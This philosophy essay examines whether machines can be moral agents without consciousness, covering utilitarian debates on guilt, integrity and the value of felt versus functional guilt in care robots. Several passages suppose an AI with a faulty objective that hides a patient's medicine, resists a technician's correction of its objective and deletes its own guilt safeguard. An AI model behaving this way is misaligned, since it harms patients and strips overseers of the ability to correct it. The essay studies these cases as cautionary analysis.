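Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be the robot. Semler argues that it could still act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons.

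To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. In Semler's examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, though the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, but she need not have any feeling of wanting it. Semler relies on the popular view that a state is a desire because it combines with beliefs to produce action. A rival theory ties desire to pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be something other than the desire.

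Semler's robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could know what causes pain, how pain changes people's behaviour and that people in pain want it to stop. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as counting for or against an act, and changing one's decision accordingly. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. A robot in his place could detect the bystander and count the injury against the quick route. If the street were empty, it would take the quick route.

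Semler describes moral understanding as largely the ability to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. Véliz thinks this requires at least some experience of pain or pleasure. Semler replies that people often understand the importance of experiences they have never had. For example, people who have felt only ordinary sadness can understand why depression matters without knowing what it is like, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing how an octopus feels.

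Semler also answers the argument about motivation. Most philosophers accept that people sometimes help others for the others' sake, however it makes them feel. If so, she argues, a moral motive need not aim at gaining pleasant feelings or avoiding unpleasant ones. A robot without consciousness could want other people's lives to go well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

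This answers someone who thinks that people are moral only because it feels good. It doesn't fully answer Véliz, who claims that a being must be able to feel in order to care about anything. Thea can want a marker without feeling anything, but she is able to feel, so the example doesn't show that a being that cannot feel could want one. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness and that her claim is partly speculative. She thinks she has at least shifted to Véliz the burden of explaining why a little experience of pain makes so much difference.

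Semler doesn't think anyone has built such a robot. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who are more willing to credit machines with a mental life, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that AI systems may have beliefs and desires without consciousness. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes treating the way a machine forms rules and checks for consistency as real reasoning if it works in the right way, but doesn't claim to prove that morality is possible without consciousness.

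Michael Smith's argument about goals gives one way to decide whether a welfare objective is a desire. The care robot corrects its estimate of the old man's pain to fit the world if the estimate turns out to be wrong, but if his welfare is lower than it could be, the robot changes the world to raise it. On this test, the estimate is like a belief, and the objective is like a desire for something close to what Smart's generalized benevolence aims at. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also seems to pass the test, but Semler's further conditions exclude it because it has no concept of warmth. They may also exclude a simple program that adds up numbers its designers typed in, because it has no concept of what they stand for.

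Railton similarly argues that machines could cooperate under shared norms without human-like emotions if they could regulate their own behaviour, represent what others want and know, and make commitments. He accepts that loyalty, guilt and forgiveness greatly help people to do this. But he points out that companies, universities and governments also make contracts and hold themselves to norms without having a unified consciousness. The example is suggestive at best because, as Semler notes, these organisations contain conscious people.

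He also compares moral sensitivity with translation. A good program might translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", rather than use the flat "previous years", without feeling nostalgia. He suggests that a machine could likewise model other people's states and give weight to their goals for their own sake, without reliving what they feel.

An act-utilitarian machine already gives everyone's welfare this kind of weight. It is less suited to making commitments. When the time comes to keep a promise, it calculates again and keeps the promise only if that does the most good. The calculation includes the harm of losing people's trust, but that harm may be small if nobody would find out. Guilt leads many people to keep such promises anyway. A machine that others could rely on would need something with the same effect, and the welfare formula alone doesn't provide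 it.

### Right conduct without a motive

An act utilitarian may wonder why any of this matters, since on her view the robot can do the right thing without a motive.

In her thesis, Semler discusses a case that tests this view. Camilla, an executive, has to dismiss one of two employees, and one of them is the correct choice. She has no time to decide, but company policy lets her delegate the decision to her assistant manager or an AI system. Semler stipulates that either would make the same choice as Camilla and give good reasons for it. She still thinks it would be wrong to use the AI system.

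Suppose the employee who loses her job is Fabiana, and she believes the decision was a mistake. If the assistant manager made the decision, he may have wronged her, and she can demand an apology or compensation. The AI system can harm her, but on Semler's view it can't wrong her, any more than the wind wrongs a man when it knocks him over. Fabiana can complain that Camilla left the decision to a machine, but Semler thinks this is different from complaining that she lost her job unfairly.

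An act utilitarian will ask how this affects anyone's welfare. Fabiana may feel worse about losing her job to a machine's decision, and complaints may help the company correct its mistakes. If these effects are the same whichever option Camilla chooses, an act utilitarian sees nothing wrong with using the AI system. Semler's objection depends on Fabiana's right to a decision that could wrong her, and act utilitarianism doesn't recognise rights of that kind. The case therefore won't persuade an act utilitarian, though it may persuade others that act utilitarianism leaves something out.

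People can judge that a machine's past acts were right without mentioning a motive, but it is harder to know in advance that its future acts will be right. People trust a nurse with a new kind of patient partly because they think she cares about her patients and will go on caring. To trust the robot in the same way, they need to know something about what produces its behaviour, for example that it aims at everyone's welfare and estimates that welfare well. But Semler and Railton offer an objective that leads to right acts in new cases as the substitute for a felt desire, so people who predict the robot's conduct this way are relying on something that functions as a motive.

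### The welfare maximiser and its objective

A pure welfare maximiser can't be like Carl, who felt no inclination to give away the car he said he ought to give away. Its program carries out whichever act scores highest, and it has no other desires that could interfere. Its battery may run out before it reaches the old man, but that isn't indifference. If giving an act the highest score counts as judging it best, the machine fits internalism perfectly. (This is true only of a program that takes its choice straight from the scores. A language model may describe one act as best and then do another.)

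The same design means the machine cannot detect that its objective is wrong. Suppose a programmer types a minus sign in the wrong place, so that the care robot maximises the opposite of welfare. Waking the old man now scores 2.8 and letting him sleep scores 3.6, so the robot lets him sleep. If it can hide the tablets, doing so may score even higher. The robot pursues the new objective as reliably as the old one because it has no other standard to check the result against.

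Less obvious mistakes have the same effect. If the designer counts smiles instead of happiness, the robot will try to produce smiles, and calculating more accurately will only make it better at producing them.

Véliz makes a similar point about algorithms in general. Some American colleges charge high fees for degrees that don't improve graduates' job prospects. They use algorithms to find potential customers in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms can't ask whether it is right to prey on these people, and they can't resign. She adds that a killer robot can't consider the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist.

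An act-utilitarian weapon could do part of what Véliz says is impossible. It would stop killing if it calculated that killing lowered total welfare, but it could not decide that total welfare was the wrong goal.

Véliz thinks that algorithms can't question their goals because they don't feel, but a simpler explanation is that everything in the program serves one goal. She cites the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This explains, without reference to feeling, why a more intelligent welfare maximiser would not correct its objective. A machine that could suffer might be just as unable to question its goal if every part of it served that goal.

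A welfare maximiser might resist a change to its objective if it can foresee that a technician will make one. It may calculate that it will do less good afterwards, as it currently measures good, and try to stop him. Véliz discusses a related argument by Steve Omohundro (2008) that AI systems will tend to protect themselves because this helps them to achieve their goals. She denies that such "drives" are motives. Whether or not they are, they would protect a bad objective as well as a good one, so the robot with the misplaced minus sign would have the same reason to stop the technician from correcting it. The resistance would also end once the objective had been changed, because nothing in the machine would still favour the old one.

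### Whether moral feeling resists a bad objective

Suppose a manager shows a nurse figures suggesting that patients recover faster without painkillers at night. The nurse accepts the figures but can't bring herself to walk past a man who is moaning. Her sympathy is a response to him, not to the figures, so an error in the figures doesn't affect it. Her sympathy may also lead her to check the figures.

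Children show something like this resistance early. Railton reports that three- and four-year-olds will question a rule from someone in authority if they believe it is harmful or unfair. He thinks machines may need a similar ability. They could refuse certain commands, or be unsure enough about their goals to stop and ask for advice when they find evidence of harm. He accepts that it is dangerous to let highly capable machines question their goals, but thinks it is more dangerous to build ones that can't.

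Moral feeling is an unreliable protection, though. Mill admitted that education can attach conscience to almost anything, so a parent or a government can change what people feel guilty about, though more slowly than a programmer can change a machine's objective. Semler points out that feelings can also mislead people who are trying to decide what is right. She cites Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect them. Feelings can make people resist good reasons, too. A nurse who can't bear to leave a man moaning may be unable to give a child a painful but necessary injection.

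The nurse in the example is partly protected from mistakes because she can check her sympathy and her calculations against each other. Either may be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong in the same way at the same time. A machine could have a similar check without feeling anything. An engineer might add a separate alarm that detects distress, stops the robot and calls a person. If the misplaced minus sign led the robot to hide the tablets, the old man's groans would set off the alarm.

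With the alarm, the robot sometimes doesn't do what its formula scores highest. An act utilitarian can accept this if the alarm leads to better results overall, since she can keep the formula as her criterion of rightness without using it as the whole decision procedure. But someone could switch the alarm off, just as years of callous training could dull the nurse's sympathy.

### Disputes about words and disputes about conduct

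Véliz and Semler could spend ten years watching a robot bring the old man his tablet, agree about everything it would do next, and still disagree about whether it had a motive. They would then be disagreeing about whether words such as "motive", "value" and "reason" apply only to beings that can feel.

Calling a machine a moral agent can still have practical effects. Véliz worries that if people call algorithms moral agents, they will blame the algorithms and let the designers escape responsibility. She also thinks it makes no sense to punish something that feels nothing, since locking a robot in a cell would only be for show. Semler believes an unconscious agent could in principle deserve praise or blame. But she doesn't think existing AI systems are moral agents, so she has no reason to blame them in place of the people who make and use them. Sparrow also holds designers and users responsible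 for what their machines do.

Other parts of the dispute concern how machines will behave, and researchers can test these without settling what a motive is. They can test whether a robot without emotions copes with cases its programmers did not foresee, keeps agreements, and stops when it has evidence that it is doing harm.

Some arguments treat the two kinds of question as one. *The heart of an AI* argues that AI can't at present make appropriate moral judgements because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy. It compares a machine with a researcher who has studied pigeons for years and can predict their routes, but can't navigate by the Earth's magnetic field as they do. But she could still find her way with a compass, even though she lacks the pigeons' sense.

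The article also describes a scene from the film *I, Robot*. In its version, a policeman and a twelve-year-old girl are trapped in sinking cars, and a robot can save only one of them. It saves the policeman because it estimates his chance of survival at 30% and the girl's at 28%. The article presents this as a case where the lack of moral emotion matters, but the robot may simply have had the wrong objective, since it compared the chances of survival and ignored how much life each person had left. If the policeman could expect another 40 good years and the girl another 70, trying to save him would be worth 0.30 × 40 = 12 expected years, and trying to save her 0.28 × 70 = 19.6. On those numbers, a welfare maximiser would have chosen the girl without feeling sympathy for either.

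## Arguments about the sum: whether the agent's own feelings should count

If waking people distresses the care robot, that distress goes into the total and can change which act is best. The same holds for a person who feels terrible after doing the most good, and a utilitarian has to decide whether that suffering counts. Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), argued that utilitarians face a problem whether they count it or ignore it.

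### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, so few jobs suit him. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older chemist answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on anyway and the job will go to a rival who will push the research harder.

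Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into the square of a South American town. Soldiers have tied up twenty villagers against a wall and are about to shoot them as a warning to people who protest against the government. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, the captain offers to let Jim kill one villager and says he will then free the other nineteen. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

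Williams thought that utilitarians must tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and must find both answers obvious. He believed the first answer was wrong and the second was probably right, but not obviously so. Many people feel more responsible for what they do themselves than for what they fail to stop others doing. Utilitarians give this distinction no weight in itself. In Jim's case, they compare one death with twenty, and it doesn't matter to them whether Jim or Pedro fires.

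A utilitarian could try to make room for this feeling by counting what the act does to Jim. Suppose each death costs 100 units of welfare, and that shooting a man would leave Jim with remorse costing him 50 over the rest of his life, half as bad as being killed. (Williams gives no numbers, so these are invented.)

| Act | Villagers killed | Loss from deaths | Jim's remorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
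| Jim shoots one | 1 | −100 | −50 | −150 |
| Jim refuses | 20 | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |

Jim ought to refuse only if his remorse at shooting would be worse than nineteen deaths, which together count for 1,900. He might well feel remorse at refusing too, once the relatives told him that he could have saved nineteen people, and his remorse at shooting would then have to be even worse. Williams remarked that a utilitarian can give these feelings only a small weight because they are, at best, "one man's feelings".

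George's feelings make up a larger share of what is at stake. Suppose his salary is worth 30 to his family, and keeping the zealous rival out of the laboratory is worth 10 to everyone else. If his misery at work counts as −25, the total is 15 and he should take the job. If it counts as −45, the total is −5 and he should turn the job down.

### Whether guilt can show that an act is wrong

Suppose George's misery is guilt, and he feels guilty only when he believes he has done wrong. As a good utilitarian, he also believes that an act is wrong only if some other act has a better total. Without his guilt, taking the job totals 40 and refusing totals 0. Williams pointed out that George then does nothing wrong by taking the job, so if he is rational he won't feel guilty, and there will be no guilt to add to the sum.

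The circle is easier to see if George tries each assumption in turn. If he assumes that taking the job is right, he will feel no guilt and the total will be 40, so taking it will be right. If he assumes that it is wrong, his guilt will lower the total by 45, to −5, so taking it will be wrong. Each assumption confirms itself, so he can't use his guilt to choose between them. In Jim's case, only the assumption that shooting is right holds. Even if he thinks shooting is wrong and suffers for it, the total will be −150, which is still far better than the −2,000 if he refuses.

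People also feel guilty about acts they know were right. Williams said this guilt is irrational from a utilitarian standpoint because it does no good. A utilitarian should try not to encourage it, and giving it much weight in decisions would encourage it. There is also an argument for giving it no weight at all.

Suppose most people in a town are so prejudiced against a small, harmless minority that they hate the sight of them. Expelling the minority would cause each of its 100 members a loss of 50 and relieve each of the 10,000 other citizens of a discomfort of 1. The total gain of 10,000 exceeds the total loss of 5,000, so the sum favors expulsion. A utilitarian who finds this result unacceptable can refuse to count any pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But to be consistent, that utilitarian must also refuse to count Jim's and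 George's guilt.

A hedonist will find this rule hard to accept. A passenger's terror of flying may be irrational, but it is still a pain, and a doctor is right to consider it when giving her a sedative. The utilitarian could keep counting the townspeople's discomfort and try to cure their prejudice instead, but Williams stipulated that this would be slow and would probably fail. So utilitarians must either accept that prejudice can justify an expulsion or give up the claim that a pain counts whatever its cause.

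### Integrity

Williams's deeper complaint was about what the calculation does to the person making it. Jim's horror at the idea of shooting a bound man expresses his thought that shooting the man would be wrong. To write −50 in the table, he has to treat the horror like a headache, as an unpleasant thing that will happen to him if he fires. People who tell him not to be squeamish are asking him to do the same. If he writes 0 instead, because the feeling is irrational, he is still ignoring the thought it expresses. Williams thought that people know what they can and cannot live with partly through such feelings, and that someone who regards them as events outside his moral self loses his integrity "in the most literal way".

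The same goes for commitments. George may have built much of his life around opposing these weapons. The utilitarian counts George's satisfaction in living by that commitment, finds it too small to outweigh the other effects, and tells him to set the commitment aside. His duty then depends largely on the plans of a rival he has never met. Williams said that this turns a man into a channel that takes in everyone's projects and puts out the best decision.

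His own example of the town shows a difficulty with this, because the prejudiced citizens may also feel that their disgust expresses a moral truth and that anyone who calls it mere discomfort is attacking their integrity. A feeling can be central to someone's moral identity and still be a bad guide. Williams thought people should begin by trying to understand their reactions, instead of discounting them or adding them to the sum. He did not claim that integrity settles such cases.

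A pure welfare maximiser can't lose its integrity in this way, since it has no convictions apart from the formula. Its designers built it to be the channel that Williams describes. The objection would apply to a machine only if it also had commitments or trained feelings that the calculation could override.

### Hare's archangel and prole

R. M. Hare thought that a utilitarian could explain Jim's horror, and even approve of it, while still telling him to shoot. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) described a case in which he has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river, and an old friend from Australia turns up who has only that afternoon to see Oxford. He decides that he ought to show his friend round. He may regret that his children missed their picnic, just as he would if it had rained. He should not feel remorse, which involves thinking that he ought to have acted differently.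 But he may well feel compunction, a twinge as he breaks the promise, and Hare thought that a man who felt no twinge would be a worse man.

Compunction can be strong even when a person has no doubt about what to do. Hare imagined hiding a young woman in his luggage to get her out of East Germany, where the police want to question her about her father's escape. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies. He is certain that he ought to lie but still feels guilty, because his parents brought him up not to lie.

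To explain why such an upbringing is good, Hare described two imaginary beings. The archangel has superhuman powers of thought and knowledge, and no human weaknesses. Faced with a new situation, he sees at once what every available act would lead to, and chooses as an act utilitarian would. He needs no trained feelings. The prole, whom Hare named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think this way even when he has plenty of time. He depends on simple principles and good dispositions picked up from other people. Real people resemble both to some degree, and Hare said that the more someone resembles the archangel, the more he should think like one.

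People are poor archangels for several reasons. They often lack time and information. They also "cook" their calculations, as Hare put it, by persuading themselves that a convenient lie will do a lot of good and hardly any harm. And they can learn only fairly simple principles. Someone who decided every moral question from scratch would be like a driver who had to work out at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. So parents train their children to keep promises and tell the truth, and to feel bad when they don't. Hare would not call these principles rules of thumb, because an engineer can break a rule of thumb without feeling guilty.

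We select the principles by critical thinking, the kind the archangel does, which takes into account both how common each kind of case is and how much is at stake in it. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe crashes and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one, even though in a few crashes a belt kills a driver who would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car. Similarly, people who are horrified by killing the innocent will do much more good over their lifetimes than people who are not, and cases like Jim's are very rare. His horror is a drawback of a disposition that is well worth having. Hare replied to Williams that Jim's case shows only that decent people will reach the utilitarian conclusion with great repugnance, and that utilitarians can agree with this.

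This is a good answer to the charge that Jim's guilt must be irrational, because a feeling can be worth having in general even if it would lead to the wrong act in a particular case. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about integrity, because Jim still has to look at his horror from outside and conclude that it is a useful reaction that doesn't fit this case.

Williams returned to this point in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he objected that trained responses are a way of seeing a situation, not just a mechanism for producing good decisions when it is confusing. A person can't see the situation that way while also seeing it as the archangel does, with the responses as mere means to satisfying preferences. Hare had already replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned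 in training, all at once. The entry finds this convincing for rules of thumb, which a commander drops as soon as they stop helping him win. It is less convincing for principles that hurt to break even when there is good reason to. To feel compunction about a justified lie, a person must still think that lying is in some way bad, and critical thinking alone doesn't supply that thought.

Philosophers also disagree about how often people would have to switch between the two views. In *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, McDonough (1992) argued that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, and that people often have no ready-made rule to apply. If so, they must calculate frequently, although Hare wanted them to have trained principles because they calculate badly.

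### Judging motives by their results

Hare asked which principles do the most good when people accept them, and Robert Adams asked the same about motives. Adams defined motive utilitarianism as the view that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. On this view, whether it is better that Jim has his horror of killing depends on all its effects, including the sleepless nights it causes him and the killings it prevents.

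Adams denied that this view follows from act utilitarianism. The view concerns which motives are best to have, but an act utilitarian thinking about her character can only ask which motives it would be best to try to have, since trying is an act. A nurse who feels too guilty about small mistakes might do more good if she were calmer. But if she tries to become calmer, she may stop caring about large mistakes too. In that case, the calmer character is better by the standard for motives, but it would be wrong for her to try to acquire it.

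Engineers have more control over the motives of a machine they design than the nurse has over her own, so their attempts to produce a particular motive are more likely to succeed. They may still try to install one disposition and get another.

Peter Railton took up the problem of integrity in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He described a husband, John, who takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help one another when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might well be hurt to hear it. Another husband, Juan, says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her means a lot to him. If pressed, he adds that he thinks the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, but that isn't why he helps her.

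Juan illustrates what Railton called a sophisticated consequentialist, someone committed to leading the life with the best consequences but not to any particular way of making decisions. Such a person sometimes calculates and sometimes acts from love or habit, but he would change his way of life if he came to believe it did harm. His feelings are therefore his own, and he doesn't have to treat them as tools for producing good consequences each time he acts on them.

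Railton accepted that someone with the best dispositions will sometimes do what is wrong by the act-utilitarian standard. In his example, Juan and Linda work in different cities, and he may fly out to see her when she is low, although the fare would have done more good if given to charity. Williams had already doubted that people can really be spontaneous while reassuring themselves that their spontaneity is for the best. He also argued that if utilitarians end up asking only that the world should contain whatever dispositions are best, and these turn out not to be utilitarian, nothing is left that deserves the name of utilitarianism. An act utilitarian can reply that her criterion of rightness remains. Williams answered that her only reason for asking which acts are right is to decide what to do.

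### A machine that is fast but fallible

A computer has only some of the archangel's powers. It thinks quickly enough, but it doesn't know everything. The care robot put the chance that the old man would wake in pain at 0.2. If the true chance is 0.1, letting him sleep comes to −1.8 and waking him comes to −2.8, so the robot will wrongly wake him, however fast it calculates.

The machine also lacks some human weaknesses, since it has no reason to lie to save itself embarrassment. Yet it can favour the wrong acts without being selfish. Suppose it compares a thousand acts that are about equally good, and each of its estimates contains a random error. The act with the highest score will usually be one it has overrated, because overestimates push acts up the ranking. This distorts the result much as Hare's cooking does, but without any cheating. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse,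 and it gets worse as the machine considers more acts.

The machine can calculate well when its information is good, so it isn't a prole either. It is closer to an ordinary person with an unusual mix of strengths, which may be why designers have used Hare's two levels as a plan for machines. It can calculate more often than people can, because it is rarely short of time. Where its information is poor, it will probably do better by following general principles, such as never hiding a patient's medicine, even if it occasionally calculates that an exception would be better.

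Compunction keeps people to the principle when they are tempted to break it. A builder can get this effect without compunction, for instance by programming the machine to require very strong evidence, or to call a nurse, before it makes an exception. The machine must be able to keep to the principle even when its own calculations favor breaking it. It would abandon a rule of thumb, in Hare's sense, as soon as the calculations went against it.

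### If the machine's guilt is felt

If a builder nevertheless gives the robot guilt that it really feels, the robot becomes a moral patient, and its suffering therefore counts toward the total. None of the philosophers above considered such a machine, so the conclusion in the next paragraph is this report's own inference from the welfare formula.

Let B be the welfare that other people gain because guilt improves the robot's conduct, and let S be the suffering that the guilt causes the robot. Compared with no guilt, felt guilt changes total welfare by B − S, so it is worth having only if B is greater than S. Functional guilt that improves the robot's conduct just as much causes no suffering, so it changes the total by B. Since S is greater than zero, functional guilt is always preferable.

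For example, suppose the robot makes ten mistakes a year with people's medicines and suffers 4 units each time, 40 in total. If its guilt makes it check more carefully and prevents six further mistakes, each of which would have harmed a patient by 10 units, the gain is 60 and the net result is 20. If the guilt prevents only three, the gain is 30 and the net result is −10, so the robot would be better without it. Functional guilt would bring the full 60 or 30, because the robot would not suffer.

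The robot doesn't always have to suffer for its guilt to work. Like Mill's virtuous man, it might recoil from the thought of the act, and then it would seldom feel the full amount of guilt. But recoiling in advance can also deter it from the best act, as when its distress at waking people leads it to leave the old man without his tablet. This loss has to be subtracted from B.

The derivation assumes that felt guilt and functional guilt improve conduct equally, but there are reasons to doubt this. Felt guilt would do some extra good if it comforted a patient to know that the robot was truly sorry. But Williams observed that blame works on people largely because they think it is justified. Smart regarded praise and blame as tools for influencing conduct, and Williams doubted that a man who held this view could still blame himself, since he would know he was using blame as a tool. A robot that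 knew why its builder had given it guilt might be less influenced by the feeling for the same reason, whereas functional guilt could work without any belief that the robot deserved it.

The comparison also depends on a hedonistic theory. Someone who believes that wrongdoers ought to suffer may think a robot's guilt is worth less because it is painless, but a hedonist can't agree.

Builders have no agreed test for whether a robot with functional guilt actually feels it. If there is a chance *p* that it does, the expected value of functional guilt is B − *p*S, which is 56 when B is 60, S is 40 and *p* is 0.1. Functional guilt still does at least as well as felt guilt, because *p* can't be greater than 1, but it is no longer certain to be harmless.

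### Many copies

Williams could say that Jim's remorse weighs little because Jim is one man, but software is easy to copy, so a machine's total remorse might be large. Suppose an AI system is in Jim's place, and all its copies will remember the shooting as their own act and suffer 50 each. With 38 copies, the remorse comes to 1,900 and the two acts tie. With 39, shooting comes to −2,050, and under the formula the system should let Pedro kill all twenty villagers.

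This is a strange result, and a utilitarian will look for a better option. If the system can stop the memory from reaching the other copies, the total harm from shooting is only 150. If it can shoot without feeling anything, the total is 100. Some people would also question the arithmetic, since it is disputed whether two copies in exactly the same state have two pains or one. That objection would not apply to copies that have been working in different homes, because they would not be in the same state.

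For everyday mistakes, the case for felt guilt is weaker when machines are copies of one another. If 10,000 care robots share a fault, only one needs to find it for engineers to correct them all. If the other 9,999 also felt guilty, at 4 units of suffering each, they would add 39,996 units without improving anyone's conduct.

### A machine that edits its feelings

People can't simply decide to stop feeling guilty, but a machine with access to its own settings perhaps could. It would then escape Williams's dilemma, because it could delete useless guilt instead of having to choose between counting it and ignoring it. According to the formula, it should do so whenever S is greater than B.

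But the machine would be relying on its own estimate of B, which could be wrong. If the care robot with the misplaced minus sign had guilt that stopped it when the old man groaned, the guilt might save him. But the robot's faulty objective would count the guilt as a hindrance, so if the robot could edit its feelings, it would remove the guilt first. Guilt can protect against a mistaken calculation only if the machine can't turn it off, so a builder who wants this protection has to prevent the machine from adjusting its own guilt, and accept that it will keep some guilt it would be better without.

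A machine that can change its own feelings could go further than deleting guilt and turn up its own pleasure as far as it will go. If this pleasure is greater than everything its patients lose when it stops looking after them, hedonistic act utilitarianism requires it to leave them. A larger machine, or a million copies doing the same, would make the argument stronger.

Smart considered a human version of this, a man who gets constant pleasure from electrodes in his brain. He suggested that the word "happy" is partly evaluative, so people use it only for satisfactions they approve of. Williams asked where a strict utilitarian could get this approval, except from more satisfaction. He also didn't think it helped that people dislike the prospect of such a life, because if they would enjoy it once they had it, a utilitarian should regard the dislike as a mistake.

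A preference theorist can say that few people want a world of machines enjoying themselves, and an objective-list theorist can say that pleasure is only one good among several. The hedonist can't give either reply, but she can avoid the problem by building machines that don't feel.

### The affect dilemma

The argument so far supports building machines with functional affect at most. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz recognised the strength of this argument but still concluded that researchers should build machines with genuine affect. His dilemma is that machines without affect will hurt people, while machines with it may suffer.

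A robot without affect can hurt people even if it does its job well. When a robot helps an elderly woman out of bed and she winces, she will expect some sign of sympathy. If its face stays blank, she may conclude that it doesn't care, because people read meaning into a lack of expression. The robot could fake sympathy, but a bad imitation will upset her, and a good one may lead her to become attached to a robot that has no feelings for her and could exploit her attachment. Genuine affect would avoid the deception. But if the robot's emotions differ from human ones, the mismatch could hurt both of them, and if they are like human ones, the robot will be able to suffer as people do.

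Scheutz regarded machines with affect as the lesser evil, and he gave five reasons for developing them:

1. Computer models of emotion help scientists to test theories about people. They can run a model, compare its predictions with what people do and revise the theory.
2. Affect helps an agent with limited time and computing power to make decisions that are good enough. It can interrupt other processes in an emergency, direct attention and bring up relevant memories.
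3. It may help machines to make ethical decisions. A full utilitarian calculation needs far more data than a machine can gather under time pressure, and rules don't cover cases that their designers never foresaw.
4. Sufficiently complex machines will have affective states whether or not anyone wants them to, so researchers need to learn how to prevent the harmful ones.
5. A robot with feelings of its own could return people's affection, which would prevent one-sided emotional bonds.

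The reasons concerning science, limited resources and ethical decisions call for states that function like emotions, and functional affect may be enough for all of them. Scheutz was cautious about how much these reasons show. He expected experiments to find that emotion-like mechanisms beat other methods at some tasks but not at others. He also said that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions, since a machine might reach them by reasoning alone and some emotions lead to bad ones. He suggested that negative affect could keep a machine from acting unethically if it were tied to the right corrective action. He put "experience" in quotation marks when he described this, and admitted that someone would have to specify what the word meant.

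The argument from one-sided bonds is the only one that clearly requires the machine to feel. Scheutz argued that people form attachments to robots automatically, even to a robot vacuum cleaner, and that designers will find this difficult or impossible to prevent. He proposed trading the possible suffering of machines, including unrequited love, against the suffering of people. An act utilitarian can accept such a trade if it reduces suffering overall, but Scheutz gives no estimates. He also says little about how a robot's capacity for heartbreak would protect its owner, and many people get hurt in relationships where both sides have feelings. If a company sells a million such robots, the machines could suffer more in total than their owners would have if the robots felt nothing.

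Scheutz's claim that affect is unavoidable is a more serious challenge to the derivation about guilt, which assumed that a builder can give a machine functional guilt without felt guilt. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, he suggested that emotions such as guilt arise when a complex mind partly loses control of its own thinking, so that its attention keeps returning to a past event. Nobody has to design this, just as no programmer designs thrashing, a fault in which an operating system gets stuck moving data in and out of memory. A machine built enough like a human mind would be liable to guilt in the same way, and Scheutz thought that if it were also aware of its own states, it would be aware of the guilt.

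He did not prove that such a machine would suffer, and a care robot may never need a mind of that kind. If he is right, builders of more complex machines can't choose painless guilt and have to ask whether B is greater than S. They might still be able to keep S small. An operating system can detect that it is close to thrashing and suspend some tasks until it recovers, and Scheutz thought a machine might prevent most of its negative states in a similar way.

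## Designs that calculate welfare without feeling

Scheutz thought that sufficiently complex machines would have feelings whether or not anyone wanted them to. The act-utilitarian machines designed so far are too simple for that to be a worry. They estimate welfare, or have someone else estimate it, and then do the arithmetic. Several designers think this could make the machines better than people at deciding what to do.

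### Jeremy

Jeremy, the program with which Anderson and colleagues began their research, gets all its information from its user. The user types in a description of an act and the name of someone it affects, then picks from two lists how pleasant or unpleasant the act would be for that person and how likely this is. The user repeats this for each person and each act.

Jeremy turns the answers into numbers. "Very pleasurable" becomes 2, "somewhat pleasurable" 1, and so on down to −2 for "very displeasurable". "Very likely" becomes 0.8, "somewhat likely" 0.5 and "not very likely" 0.2. Jeremy then multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each act and displays the act with the highest total.

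A user might enter the case of the old man who has fallen asleep without his painkiller like this:

| Act | Person | Pleasure or displeasure | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake him | Father | Somewhat displeasurable (−1) | Very likely (0.8) | −0.8 |
| Wake him | Daughter | Neither (0) | Very likely (0.8) | 0 |
| Let him sleep | Father | Very displeasurable (−2) | Not very likely (0.2) | −0.4 |
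| Let him sleep | Daughter | Very displeasurable (−2) | Not very likely (0.2) | −0.4 |

Both acts come to −0.8, so Jeremy rates them as equally right. Waking him was better with the finer numbers used earlier, where being woken was a fifth as bad for him as a night in pain. On Jeremy's five-point scale, it is half as bad. The user also can't enter the chance that he takes the tablet and then lies awake, because the screen accepts only one amount and one likelihood for each person. If the user had chosen "somewhat displeasurable" from the menu for the daughter's night, letting him sleep would have come to −0.6, and Jeremy would have rated it the better act.

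The screen doesn't ask how long a pleasure or pain would last, though Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, note that Bentham's arithmetic probably needs a scale for duration as well as intensity. A fuller version of the calculation is

net pleasure = Σ intensity × duration × probability, summed over everyone affected.

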